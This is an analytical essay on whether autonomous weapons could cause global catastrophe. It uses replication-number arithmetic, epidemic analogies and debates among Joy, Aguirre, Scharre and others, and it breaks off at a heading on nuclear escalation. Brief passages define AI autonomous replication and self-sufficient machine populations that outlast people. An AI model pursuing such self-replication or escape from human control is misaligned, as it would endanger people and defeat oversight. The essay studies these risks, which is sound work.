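# Persistence and self-replication in the catastrophic risk of autonomous weapons

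## Autonomous weapons, global catastrophe and the two missing capabilities

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Armed forces have had simple kinds for decades, and small, cheap flying ones have appeared in the war in Ukraine. Researchers who study global catastrophic risk, the risk of events that kill millions of people across the world, disagree about whether autonomous weapons pose such a risk.

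Part of the disagreement is about whether autonomous weapons could threaten many millions of people, or everyone, without two capabilities they now lack: persistence and self-replication. A small battery-powered drone flies for about half an hour. Then somebody has to fetch, recharge and relaunch it or, if it carried a bomb into its target, build another. No population of machines with both capabilities exists. Such a population would generate its own power, repair itself and build its own successors from raw materials, and it would keep going even if there were no people left.

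### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Definitions of autonomous weapons are based on what a weapon does rather than how it looks. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that many military drones are not autonomous, because a remote pilot picks the target, and that some autonomous weapons contain no artificial intelligence. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further operator input. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) call this the standard view but object that it is very broad, because it includes missile interceptors and landmines.

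*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported that 128 states agreed on a text about lethal autonomous weapons in September 2026. In a session transcribed by the United Nations, the chair of the talks explained that the wording covers systems based on what they can do rather than the purpose their designers intended. A system still counts if people set a class of targets and the system decides which objects in that class to attack.

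Israel's Harpy and Harop drones are among the older examples. Roboticist Noel Sharkey's 2020 Scientific American article, *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*, describes how they cruise in search of radar signals, determine whether a signal comes from friend or foe, and dive onto hostile sources. The Phalanx gun on American warships and Israel's Iron Dome shoot at incoming missiles and rockets, with only seconds to react. Sharkey does not call those two fully autonomous, since they are local and defensive and do not aim at people, but they qualify under the Pentagon's definition.

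A more recent example comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. He says that in a test around mid-2024, ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their communications link, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers with no human involved in the final decision. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), and officially Ukraine fields no such weapons.

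Investigators have much more evidence about a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a gas station. According to Ukrainian experts cited in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station, and it used stored images of the terrain to stay on course. On the approach, the object to attack was chosen by software, which had been trained to recognize things like propane tanks. The drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

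The evidence for this is fairly good, though nearly all of it comes from one side in the war. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for an operator's signal, and none of the half dozen or so that flew together gave off radio traffic. Inside, investigators found a Jetson Orin, an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. It was not encrypted, so they could read the code that listed the kinds of object to attack. Nvidia confirmed the identity of the modules reporters photographed in two recovered drones. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article.

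The strike is also a borderline case under the definition. The chair of the UN talks distinguished a broad class of targets from a specific group the attackers have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. Here, operators had already narrowed the choice to one gas station, though the software reportedly carried out the last step.

For the question of catastrophe, it matters more that people built this drone's airframe, obtained its computer, loaded the explosive, chose the city and launched the attack. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that it takes three to six people for a single first-person-view drone (one that a pilot steers through its camera) to hit its target: a pilot for each drone in the mission, someone to watch the sensor feeds, an engineer to prepare the payload and a commander to approve the attack. Autonomous targeting can remove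 the need for the pilot and perhaps for the commander's final decision, but the attack still requires the engineer, a factory and everything that supplies the factory.

### Endurance, persistence, self-replication and closure

Endurance is how long a machine can run on one charge or one load of fuel. Persistence is how long a machine, or a whole fleet, stays able to act without people supplying energy, parts or repair. A nuclear-powered submarine has great endurance but limited persistence, because it can run for decades on one load of fuel, but its crew runs out of food in a few months and its machinery needs a dockyard. A landmine has no engine and nothing to recharge, but it is persistent because it can still kill someone many decades after it was laid.

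Self-replication means that a system makes working copies of itself, which can then make more copies. A drone factory is not self-replicating, because the drones it makes do not build factories. The replication number, R, is the average number of working copies a unit makes before it fails, and a population grows only if R is above 1. R is zero for the armed drones in service today. They are a finite stock, which means that their number is fixed at launch and can only fall unless people make more.

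Closure, the last of the basic terms, is the share of a system's parts, materials, energy and know-how that the system can supply itself. Even a large state's arms industry falls short of full closure. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone came from an American company that says it does not sell the part in Russia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* cites a Ukrainian estimate that about 60 percent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China. Near-complete closure may not help much, because a robot factory that makes 99 percent of what it needs still stops when its stores of the remaining 1 percent run out. Whoever supplies that 1 percent can stop the factory by withholding it.

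These properties can occur separately. A landmine persists but does not multiply. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network, can go from one copy to thousands within hours, but it has no body. Every copy runs on a computer that people built and keep powered, so the worm's closure is very low, and there can never be more copies than vulnerable computers.

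Self-replication can provide persistence, though. If a population of machines has full closure and its R stays at 1 or more, the population persists even if each machine wears out quickly, much as mayflies have existed for hundreds of millions of years. Durability does not enable replication, and mines, for example, have never produced more mines.

Two further terms apply these ideas to artificial intelligence. Autonomous replication means that an AI program, like a computer worm, obtains computing power and runs working copies of itself without human help. Self-sufficient AI means AI systems with the machines and industry to maintain and multiply themselves if all people were gone. A program could be capable of autonomous replication and still be very far from self-sufficient.

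Debates about how to define autonomous weapons have focused on issues other than persistence and self-replication. Lundgren and Wood offer ten refinements that a lawyer or policymaker might add to a basic definition, including the level of autonomy, the tasks it covers, whether the weapon targets people or equipment, whether it can move, whether it works in a swarm, and whether it attacks with explosives, jamming, computer code or propaganda. None of the ten is about running time, resupply or copying. The list is deliberately open-ended, so these could be added, but it suggests that attention has gone mostly to who decides on the attack.

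### How many deaths make a global catastrophe

There is no agreed threshold for a global catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Cirkovic offered early and influential guidance, which Maas, Matteucci and Cooke quote in a chapter on military AI. They suggested that an event that kills 10,000 people, such as a major earthquake or an act of nuclear terrorism, might not qualify, but one that kills 10 million people or does $10 trillion of economic damage would, even if some part of the world was unharmed.

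That leaves a gap of three orders of magnitude. Maas and colleagues set their threshold within it, at one million or more deaths across at least several regions of the world, within minutes to several years. They explain that the exact threshold hardly matters for many risks in this field, because those would kill hundreds of millions of people or everyone. They need one for military AI, where some plausible scenarios end with hundreds of thousands or a few million dead and it is unclear whether the toll would go higher. Global catastrophe here means at least a million deaths across several world regions, unless a writer names another figure. Extinction, the death of every human being, is the most extreme threshold and very different from global catastrophe.

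Whether autonomous weapons could cause a catastrophe depends a good deal on which of these thresholds is used. Suppose, for illustration, that someone launches ten million single-use drones across several continents and that one in ten kills one person. The million deaths would meet the threshold of Maas and colleagues but fall well short of Bostrom and Cirkovic's 10 million, and more than 99.9 percent of humanity would still be alive when the drones ran out. Killing everyone at the same rate would take over 80 billion drones, and the rate would fall because the last survivors would be scattered, warned and hard to find.

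The definition's time limit would also exclude a persistent fleet that killed 50,000 people a year, even though it would kill a million people in twenty years.

So a person can consistently believe that mass-produced drones could cause a global catastrophe but could never cause extinction. I suspect some of the disagreement over these weapons arises because people have different thresholds in mind.

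### What a difference in kind would be

"Different in kind" means no more than "much worse" unless there is a test for it. The test has two parts. The harm is no longer limited by what people built and launched, and it continues after they stop supplying the weapons. Self-replication bears on the first part and persistence on the second. Writers on the subject seldom state the whole distinction this sharply, so it has to be pieced together from several authors who each argued for only part of it.

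The Zaporizhzhia drone fails both parts. A minefield passes the second but fails the first, since the number of mines limits how many people it can kill. A computer worm passes the first, at least until it runs out of computers to infect, but fails the second once people switch those computers off. Producing drones faster fails both, because it raises the cap only for as long as people have the money, chips and will to continue. A contagious biological weapon arguably passes both for as long as it finds new hosts. The idea of a weapon that multiplies is therefore not new, but nobody has a robotic one.

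A weapon that fails the test can still be dangerous. Nuclear warheads do not replicate or maintain themselves, but a large nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people. This is why there are three competing views on how important the distinction is.

The first view is that persistence and self-replication are decisive, because armed machines without them are a finite stock that runs down, and only a machine population that sustains itself and grows could threaten everyone. The second is that mass production is enough, since people can build and launch killing machines by the million without the machines' help. The third is that escalation to war is enough. Sharkey imagines a sensor fault in 2040 that sets Russian and NATO machines fighting along the border within seconds, too fast for commanders to understand, until leaders on both sides are close to using nuclear weapons. Maas and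 colleagues doubt that swarms of autonomous weapons will be a global catastrophic risk in the near term, given production limits and costs, and see considerably more danger in combining AI with nuclear weapons.

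## The case that persistence and self-replication make a different kind of threat

The view that persistence and self-replication are decisive rests on arithmetic simple enough to do by hand. It begins with weapons that have neither.

### A stock that runs down

Suppose that someone launches N armed machines. Each works for an average time T before it breaks, runs out of fuel or falls to enemy fire. While it works it does harm at an average rate k, which might be deaths per hour. If the machines cannot copy themselves, the total harm is about

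N × k × T

and then it stops. Doubling any of the three quantities doubles the total, but as long as all three are finite, so is the harm.

Suppose 1,000 small drones can each fly for half an hour and kill an average of two people an hour. Each would kill one person on average, for a total of 1,000 deaths. If the same drones kept killing at that rate for a year, which contains 17,520 half-hours, they would kill about 17.5 million people, more than Bostrom and Cirkovic's 10 million.

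This ignores ammunition, and each drone would need 17,520 lethal shots. A drone that blows itself up kills at most one person, however long it can wait. Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* builds this limit into a simple model of drone swarms, though it also argues that drones would need days to years of independent operation to pose a serious threat. A longer life only improves such a drone's odds of finding its one victim, so persistence multiplies the harm in full only if the machine can also rearm.

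### What copying adds

Now let each machine build b copies of itself per unit of time. Over its life it makes b × T copies, which is the replication number:

R = b × T

If R is 0.5, the first 1,000 machines build 500, those build 250, and so on. The series 1 + R + R² + … adds up to 1/(1 − R) as long as R is below 1, so the total harm becomes

N × k × T / (1 − R)

An R of 0.5 doubles the harm and an R of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. The harm could be dreadful, but the machines still die out. As R approaches 1, the multiplier grows without limit. Above 1, the formula no longer applies, because each generation has more machines than the one before. The population then grows until something external stops it, such as a shortage of materials or people destroying the machines faster than they multiply.

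The effect of a small difference in R is hard to see at first. The table compares an R of 0.9 with an R of 1.1, starting from 1,000 machines. The figures are rounded and exclude outside interference.

| Generations after the first | Machines in that generation, R = 0.9 | Total built, R = 0.9 | Machines in that generation, R = 1.1 | Total built, R = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
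| 10 | 350 | 6,900 | 2,600 | 18,500 |
| 50 | 5 | 9,950 | 117,000 | 1.3 million |
| 100 | 0 | 10,000 | 13.8 million | 152 million |

The totals differ by less than a factor of three after ten generations, but by a factor of about 15,000 after a hundred, by which time one population is extinct.

The mathematics comes from the study of infectious disease, where R is the average number of people each infected person infects. *Extracting key information from historical data to quantify the transmission dynamics* describes Theophil Lotz's late 19th-century model, in which every case of smallpox led to two more. Arinaminpathy and McLean (2009), in *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections*, give the same multiplier, 1/(1 − R), as the average size of an outbreak when R is below 1. Outbreaks average about 1.1 cases when R is 0.1 and ten when R is 0.9, but they are certain to die out in both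 cases.

When R is above 1, growth is possible but not guaranteed. A new population can die out through bad luck while it is small, with probability 1/Rⁿ if it starts with n members. With an R of 1.1, a population that starts with one machine would die out 91 percent of the time. If it starts with 100 machines, the chance is less than one in 10,000.

### Why the two capabilities reinforce each other

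Because R is b × T, anything that lengthens a machine's life raises the number of copies it can make. A drone that lasts half an hour has to build a working drone every half hour just to keep the population level. A machine that lasts ten years needs to build only one in a decade, so its factory can be slow and inefficient.

Suppose a machine takes 100 days to build a copy. If it lasts 50 days on average, R, the average number of copies each machine makes, is 0.5. If it lasts 90 days, R is 0.9, and the total harm is nine times as high as at 50 days, though each machine lasts only 1.8 times as long. At 110 days, R is 1.1 and the total harm has no limit within the model. Without copying, increasing the lifespan from 90 to 110 days would add only 22 percent to the harm.

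The number of weapons in the first attack also limits the harm they can do, unless they can replicate, in which case it mostly affects how soon the harm comes. A population that starts with one machine and doubles every month reaches about 8.6 billion, more than the number of people alive, in 33 months. Starting with 1,000 machines shortens this by only ten months.

Defence changes in the same way. If defenders destroy 99.9 percent of a finite stock before it attacks, they prevent 99.9 percent of the harm. If they destroy 99.9 percent of the doubling population and then stop, they delay the harm by ten months. To hold the population level, they must destroy half of it every month, which means ten machines a month when there are 20 and ten million a month when there are 20 million. The best reason to call self-replication a difference in kind is probably that a very good but incomplete defence,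 which would be enough against any finite stock, only postpones the harm.

### Joy's essay and the robots that run out of fuel

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the argument about replication famous with *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanobots (robots on a molecular scale) differ from earlier weapons because they can copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control."

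Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years and knew about runaway copying from that work. He thought it could at worst disable a machine or take down the network, but that runaway copying in robotics, genetic engineering or nanotechnology could do substantial damage in the physical world.

The essay's second argument is that the new technologies would put mass destruction within reach of small groups, because using them would require only knowledge. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological programs tended to need large-scale activities. Replication makes this worse, because an attacker has to build only the first machine. Joy saw a precedent in the US decision to abandon biological weapons, because they took enormous effort to make but rogue states or terrorists could then have duplicated them easily.

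The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler described tiny replicators that could outcompete living plants and bacteria. Joy also feared that a single laboratory accident could release them.

Joy's essay also treats the nuclear arsenal as an extinction threat, so it does not claim that only replicating machines could kill everyone. It says the world could remove the nuclear threat by keeping no more than 100 warheads. Joy's argument is about intelligent robots, which Joy thought possible by 2030, not about persistence or the kind of armed drone that exists today. The argument is weak where Joy calls it "only a small step" from an intelligent robot to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself, because intelligence supplies only the know-how. The robots would still need mines, refineries, chip factories and power, and understanding these perfectly would not bring the robots any closer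 to owning them.

The argument about persistence is more common in popular writing, usually as a reason not to worry. In *Robot Apocalypse*, the cartoonist Randall Munroe, who had worked on robots at NASA, imagined every existing machine turning on humanity with no new technology. He concluded that the revolt would end quickly because the robots "would all break down or get stuck against walls." Laboratory robots would crash into doors. Most cars would be parked, and the roughly ten million on American roads at any moment would mainly endanger the people inside them. Military drones would be more dangerous, but they would soon run out of fuel and missiles, and many would be stuck in their hangars.

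In terms of the formula, Munroe's robots have a short T, a low k and no copying. Factory robots are the biggest, but they are bolted to the floor, and Munroe jokes that half would attack people by assembling things and half by not assembling things, with no real change either way. That is fair for a robot arm that welds car doors, but it would be badly wrong for a factory whose products included more factories and the machines to supply them. Smithsonian magazine's *Why You Should Stop Worrying About the Robot Apocalypse* (2012) retold Munroe's argument and mentioned in passing a Wired report about US Navy work toward swarms of drones that could reproduce themselves. If that work succeeded, it would remove one of the assumptions behind Munroe's reassurance, that robots do not copy themselves.

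Some of the reasons for reassurance are also out of date. The Zaporizhzhia drone needed no pilot, so at least some machines can now see well enough not to get stuck, although that drone still carried only one warhead and could fly only once.

Munroe made an exception for nuclear weapons, because compromised computers could deceive the people who turn the launch keys. A warhead's k is so high that it hardly matters how small its T is. The stalled-robots argument is a good reason to think that today's robots would run down, but it doesn't support the claim that every weapon that runs down is harmless.

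### Anthrax and smallpox

Biological weapons offer a rough comparison, since no one can test the argument on armed robots that copy themselves. Anthrax comes from a bacterium whose spores can survive for up to decades without nutrients or water, according to the US military's public health sheet *Anthrax* (2023), which puts the death rate for untreated inhalation anthrax above 85 percent. The bacteria multiply inside a victim, but anthrax is not contagious, so R, the average number of other people each victim infects, is about zero.

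Each case of smallpox is short-lived, but the disease continues because new cases replace the old ones. *Emergence of oscillations in a simple epidemic model with demographic data* gives an R (the average number of people each case infects) of roughly 3 to 7, a contagious period of 14 to 24 days, and a death rate of about 30 percent. A person who is contagious for 20 days and infects five others causes a new case every four days on average.

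The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Public Health Assessment of Potential Biological Terrorism Agents* (Rotz, Khan and colleagues, 2002), which scored anthrax above smallpox for illness, death, and ease of production and distribution. Smallpox received the top score for spread between people, and anthrax received zero.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) estimates that smallpox killed perhaps 500 million people in the 20th century alone. The anthrax letters of 2001 in the United States infected 17 people and killed five, and a release of anthrax from a single point killed at least 66. Smallpox is less deadly and less durable than anthrax, but it has killed millions of times as many people as these two incidents together.

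But that gap overstates the case. Smallpox had been circulating naturally among much of humanity, while nobody has ever released anthrax over several large cities at once, and a big enough release could kill a great many people. Rotz and colleagues put both agents in their top category for preparedness, so for the CDC's purposes a weapon that does not spread could be as urgent as one that does. The comparison supports the narrower claim that deaths from anthrax are limited by how much of it reaches people, while smallpox can spread and kill many more people than the first release infected.

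The comparison with smallpox may also understate the danger of machines, because smallpox needs living people to spread. *The Characteristics of Pandemic Pathogens* (Adalja, Watson and colleagues, 2018) describes a common theory that a microbe which kills too many of its hosts runs out of new ones and dies out. It adds that the theory does not apply to diseases that can survive in the environment without a host. Many of the diseases able to wipe out amphibian species are of this type, including the chytrid fungus of frogs and salamanders. Machines that built themselves from ore and sunlight would resemble the fungus in this respect. Killing people would not slow their reproduction and might remove the only check on it.

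### Growth, lethality and intent

R measures only how fast a population grows. The viruses that cause most common colds spread easily but kill almost nobody. A population of machines with an R of 2 and a k of zero would be a nuisance, or perhaps commercially useful. Adalja and colleagues, who interviewed more than 120 experts, list efficient spread between people as only one of the likely traits of a catastrophic pathogen, along with an appreciable death rate, a population without immunity and the lack of an effective treatment. The death rate does not have to be very high. The 1918 flu killed about 2.5 percent of those infected, but that was more than 50 million people.

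Someone who fears self-replicating weapons therefore needs a reason beyond the growth model to expect that the machines would kill and go on killing. People might build them to do so, or, as in Drexler's scenario, the machines might use up things that people need to live, without any intent to harm.

R is not a fixed property of the agent either. *What was the primary mode of smallpox transmission?* explains that R depends on how often people come into contact, and therefore on the environment. It adds that many modern buildings recirculate air, which older ones did not do in the same way. *Transmission patterns of smallpox*, a review of outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War, cites estimates from 3 to 6.9 and warns against using any single figure because outbreaks varied so widely with circumstances. Similarly, a machine that can copy itself in a warehouse full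 of spare parts may have an R of zero in a field, where it has no parts to use.

Monkeypox has crossed the threshold of R = 1 in both directions. *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution* lists it among the infections with an R below 1, which cause "stuttering chains" of cases that inevitably end. *Modelling human-to-human transmission of monkeypox* (Grant, Luong Nguyen and Breban, 2020) argued that its epidemic potential would keep rising because immunity had been fading since smallpox vaccination stopped. This gradual loss of immunity made sustained spread possible, and large outbreaks followed in 2022. *Estimating the Global Spread of Epidemic Human Monkeypox* estimates that R was between 1 and 1.5 early in the outbreaks it studied and later fell below 1.

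People eradicated smallpox even though its R was much higher. *Protecting the Herd* calculates that with an R of 4.9, immunity in about 80 percent of the population is enough to push R below 1. In general, the fraction that must be immune is 1 − 1/R. For machines with an R of 1.1, preventing about one copy in eleven would be enough. Machines that had only just crossed the threshold would be easy to push back below it, particularly if they depended on people for even one part. Stopping a population with a high R and full closure would take far more.

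This is also why nobody should read the 33 doublings as a forecast. *Modeling for a Smallpox-vaccination Policy against Possible Bioterrorism in Japan* simulated an attack with an R of 6.87 and found more than 500 infectious people by day 33 if nobody intervened. The simulation stops at day 50 because the researchers thought it unrealistic to assume that health policy and public behavior would stay the same beyond that. Assuming that people would do nothing for 33 months while the machines kept doubling in number is much harder to defend.

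How much warning people would have is less clear. Joy thought the breakthrough to "wild self-replication" could come suddenly. Arinaminpathy and McLean modelled a similar breakthrough in evolving pathogens. In one scenario, a virus needed several mutations together before it could spread well, so its R went from 0 to 0.1, stayed there, and then jumped to 2. In one run, the virus entered the human population 6,173 times before it took hold, and only 0.16 percent of the outbreaks involved more than two people. When R instead rose in steps through 0.9, larger outbreaks gave some warning.

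Machines could follow either path. If a robotic industry lacks one last part, its R may be zero until the day it can make that part. But factories are large, and engineers can measure their closure, the share of its own supply that a factory makes. Doctors usually can't make a comparable measurement for a virus in a forest. A long record of robots failing to copy themselves would be weak evidence about the next design, and a measurement of closure would be much better.

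The growth model explains well why a replicating weapon has no built-in limit on the harm it can do, but it cannot show that the limit is low for weapons that don't replicate. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate the chance of a war that kills more than five billion people, they assume that the cause would be either contagious biological weapons, which replicate, or nuclear weapons, which don't.

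### Is persistence a difference of kind or of degree?

For a machine that cannot copy itself, persistence is a matter of degree. In the formula, one drone that works for a year counts the same as 17,520 drones that each work for half an hour. If a very large number of short-lived drones is not a different kind of threat, then neither are a few long-lived ones. Landmines also persist without copying themselves, and no minefield has ever posed a global threat.

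There are three ways to argue that persistence is more than this, and each needs an extra assumption. The first is that the machines could outlast people's ability to hide. Survivors with six months of food could outlast machines that stop after two weeks, but not machines that last for years. That is a real threshold, though it depends on the survivors' stores as much as on the machines, and the argument assumes that the machines can find and reach people who cannot fight back.

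Another possibility is that the machines can copy themselves, but only slowly. A modest improvement in durability can then raise R, the average number of copies each machine makes in its lifetime, from just below 1 to just above it, so that the population grows instead of shrinking. Persistence makes the difference in this case only because the machines can already replicate.

The last is that the fleet repairs itself well enough that it never wears out. The total harm then has no limit, even if the number of machines never grows, but the rate of harm cannot exceed N × k. If 1,000 machines each killed one person a week, they would kill 52,000 people a year, while well over 100 million babies are born each year. A fleet of constant size could terrorize a region for generations without coming close to killing everyone, unless it was enormous to begin with.

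A fleet that cannot multiply is also unlikely to be able to repair itself perfectly. Every part of every machine eventually wears out, including the parts of the machines that do the repairs. A fleet that can replace all of them, using its own materials and power, has nearly everything it needs to build another machine.

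## The case that mass production or escalation to war is enough

In the formula for a finite stock, N × k × T, the number of weapons N is finite, but people could build ten thousand or ten billion. Some writers think that numbers alone could make autonomous weapons catastrophic. Others worry more about the wars the weapons could start or the rulers they could keep in power than about the people they would kill directly.

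### The price of a mass killing

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons. He argues for both views in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020). He defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person's decision directly kill many people with very little support. Guns, tanks and aircraft do not qualify, because the number of deaths rises roughly in proportion to the number of people involved in the killing. Firing ten times as many rifles takes ten times as many soldiers, but using ten times as many autonomous drones may take no extra people, at least on the day of the attack. The definition does not require the weapon to persist or replicate itself.

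Aguirre's estimate starts with a small armed drone that factories might make for $100. If half the drones fail, each death takes two drones, or $200. Doubling that to pay for delivery gives $400 per death, so 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million and take 200,000 drones.

These inputs are guesses about a weapon that nobody sells, but the conclusion holds even with inputs much less favorable to the attacker. *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology*, an essay for a national security audience, puts the price of today's armed drones at about $500 and reports that 75 percent of drones never reach their targets. If every drone that arrived killed one person, and delivery again doubled the cost, each death would cost $4,000 and 100,000 deaths would cost $400 million, which many states could afford.

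Aguirre compares the $40 million with the cost of nuclear weapons, which is billions of dollars for development and then tens to hundreds of millions per warhead. Maas and colleagues, however, cite estimates of $4.9 million for an American B61 bomb and $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean warhead, and conclude that swarms might be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically so. But a country that has no uranium or plutonium and cannot buy a finished bomb can still buy drone parts.

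At $400 a death, a million deaths would cost $400 million and 10 million would cost $4 billion. Killing all 8.3 billion people would cost $3.3 trillion and take 16.6 billion drones, even if the last person were as easy to find as the first. So cost would not stop a rich state from crossing the usual thresholds for a global catastrophe, but it could stop one from causing extinction.

### *Slaughterbots* and its critics

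The Future of Life Institute had already made the argument from numbers in a short film, *Slaughterbots* (2017). In it, a company chief shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognizes a face, flies up to the person and kills with a small explosive charge. Terrorists soon get hold of such drones and carry out mass killings around the world. At the end, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who worked on the film, appears as himself and asks viewers to support a ban.

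Jones (2020), in *FLI’s Position on Autonomous Weapons*, explains why the Future of Life Institute wants a legally binding treaty on these weapons. Small autonomous weapons would not need the expensive supply chains that only leading military powers have, so other states and even terrorist groups could obtain them. Machines that decide faster than people would also leave less time to stop a conflict from escalating. The institute would support weaker agreements as steps toward a treaty.

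Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, published a rebuttal to the film within weeks. The opening, which his think tank, CNAS, posted as *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), calls the film great propaganda but a failure as an argument for a ban. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four assumptions he disputed: that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defense exists, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. He thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful." He wrote that something as simple as chicken wire could defeat the drones in the film.

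Scharre disputed the scale of the threat. He accepted that the technology existed, and he thought nobody could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, just as nobody can stop them from driving cars into crowds.

*The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), a blog post, quotes at length from a reply by Russell, Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark. They pointed to the Switchblade, a small American attack drone that was already in production and had a launcher for firing several, though it still needed a radio link and an operator. They argued that production would rise dramatically once one operator could launch thousands. They also estimated that such drones would probably cost less than AK-47 rifles, and that the Islamic State's 2015 budget of about $2 billion could have bought millions of the drones. At Aguirre's figure of $400 a death, $2 billion would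 pay for five million deaths, but only if the group spent its whole budget on drones and found someone to sell them.

On defenses, they cited the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. Britain had a very strong motive to stop the bombers, yet after nine months and 40,000 sorties its countermeasures were at most 1.5 percent effective. This is good evidence that an effective defense may not arrive in time, even when a country badly needs one. It is weaker evidence of catastrophe, because the Blitz killed about 43,000 civilians, roughly one per sortie, in a country of nearly 50 million people. Even when almost every attack gets through, the attacker can run out of bombs, fuel and crews while most of the targets remain.

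The war in Ukraine has since provided evidence for both sides. Jamming, one of Scharre's countermeasures, has brought down many drones, but some drones, like the one that hit Zaporizhzhia, have no link to cut. Nets work, and Ukrainians have hung them over miles of road. *Drone WMDs* doubts that anyone could protect a whole city, because attackers can bring extra drones to break through and buildings block the defenders' line of fire. Weaver, a computer security researcher who also develops low-cost autonomous drones, calls stopping such drones a hard research problem and wants governments to start work on it before they need a defense.

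A critic in the discussion under Aguirre's essay raised the more basic objection that small drones do not stay in the air for long. At 20 kilometers an hour, a swarm released from one place needs half an hour to spread over a radius of 10 kilometers. By then the first explosions would have raised the alarm. Most people would be indoors or in vehicles, and the attack would probably be over in minutes as the batteries ran out.

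*Drone WMDs* answers this with drones that land, wait on very little power, and attack when somebody comes near. They could keep this up for days or weeks until their batteries died. The essay predicts that this siege would kill more people than the first attack, because people could not go out for food or medical help. This scenario is more frightening than the film's, but it no longer rests on numbers alone, since much of the killing depends on how long the drones last. The essay also warns that swarms would appeal to rogue states as a deterrent partly because the damage would reliably stay within one city, so even this scenario falls some way short of a global catastrophe.

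### A drone for every person

The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse take the argument from numbers furthest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and that one result could be vast drone armies. They estimate that a large aircraft hangar could hold one beetle-sized lethal drone for every person on Earth, so someone could build them all quickly and in secret.

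They miscalculate the space that 10 billion drones would take up. They allow each drone 4 × 4 × 2 centimeters, which they give as 16 cubic centimeters instead of 32, so their total is 160,000 cubic meters when it should be 320,000. The correct total would not fit in their example hangar, which measures 76 × 180 × 19 meters, or about 260,000 cubic meters. Packed to the ceiling without gaps, the hangar would hold about 8.1 billion drones, slightly fewer than the number of people alive.

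The slip makes little difference, since a second hangar would solve the problem. The estimate does show that eight billion small weapons would not take up an impossibly large space, and phone makers already ship more than a billion phones a year. But it doesn't account for how the drones would reach and hit their targets. One drone per person is enough only if no drone misses, and most people live thousands of kilometers from any given hangar. Aguirre mentions gnat-sized drones that would fly at 1 kilometer an hour, which would take more than a year to travel 10,000 kilometers. A beetle-sized drone might be faster, but someone would still need to carry it most of the way.

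Maas and colleagues doubt that drones this small could do much more than reconnaissance, because of limits on power, range, computing and payload. MacAskill and Moorhouse are writing about drones produced by a technology explosion, so today's limits do not rule out their scenario. But if AI and industry had advanced that far, a fixed stock of drones might not be the main worry.

### Why the weapon need not do the copying

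A government at war does not launch one stock of weapons and stop. Suppose its factories make p weapons a day. After t days they have made p × t, and the total harm is about

p × t × k × T

where k and T are again each weapon's rate of harm and working life. Every weapon has an R, or average number of copies made, of zero. The harm still has no fixed limit, because it keeps rising for as long as the factories run. If the government also doubles its factories every year, the harm grows exponentially, though no weapon has ever built another.

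Drones can be compared to fire ant workers, which do most of the stinging but cannot breed, so R for a worker is zero. Fire ants have still spread across the American South because queens produce more workers and more queens. The factory, together with the economy that builds factories, corresponds to the queen.

MacAskill and Moorhouse make most of the points this argument needs, though they do not contrast it with the idea of self-replicating weapons. They expect advanced AI and robots to set off an "industrial explosion", in which robots earn enough within months to pay for more robots. They point out that an industrial base orders of magnitude larger than today's could build nuclear arsenals larger by a similar factor. The warheads would not need to replicate themselves for this to happen.

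The mass production argument is a good objection to looking for replication only in the weapon. Replication still matters, because something in the system has to multiply. As long as the system needs people as miners, engineers, truck drivers and taxpayers, its growth depends on them. If robots did all of that work, the factories and weapons together would be a self-replicating system.

Where the copying takes place also matters. A factory stays in one place, uses a lot of electricity and takes deliveries, so enemies can bomb it and inspectors can visit it. Russell told Breaking Defense that building a working prototype was already possible and that the barrier was mass production. He argued that no spy agency could catch everyone who makes a few drones, but that a treaty with inspections, perhaps like those for chemical weapons, could detect secret attempts to make them in bulk. Inspectors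 would have no such site to visit if machines built copies of themselves in the field.

### Escalation to nuclear war

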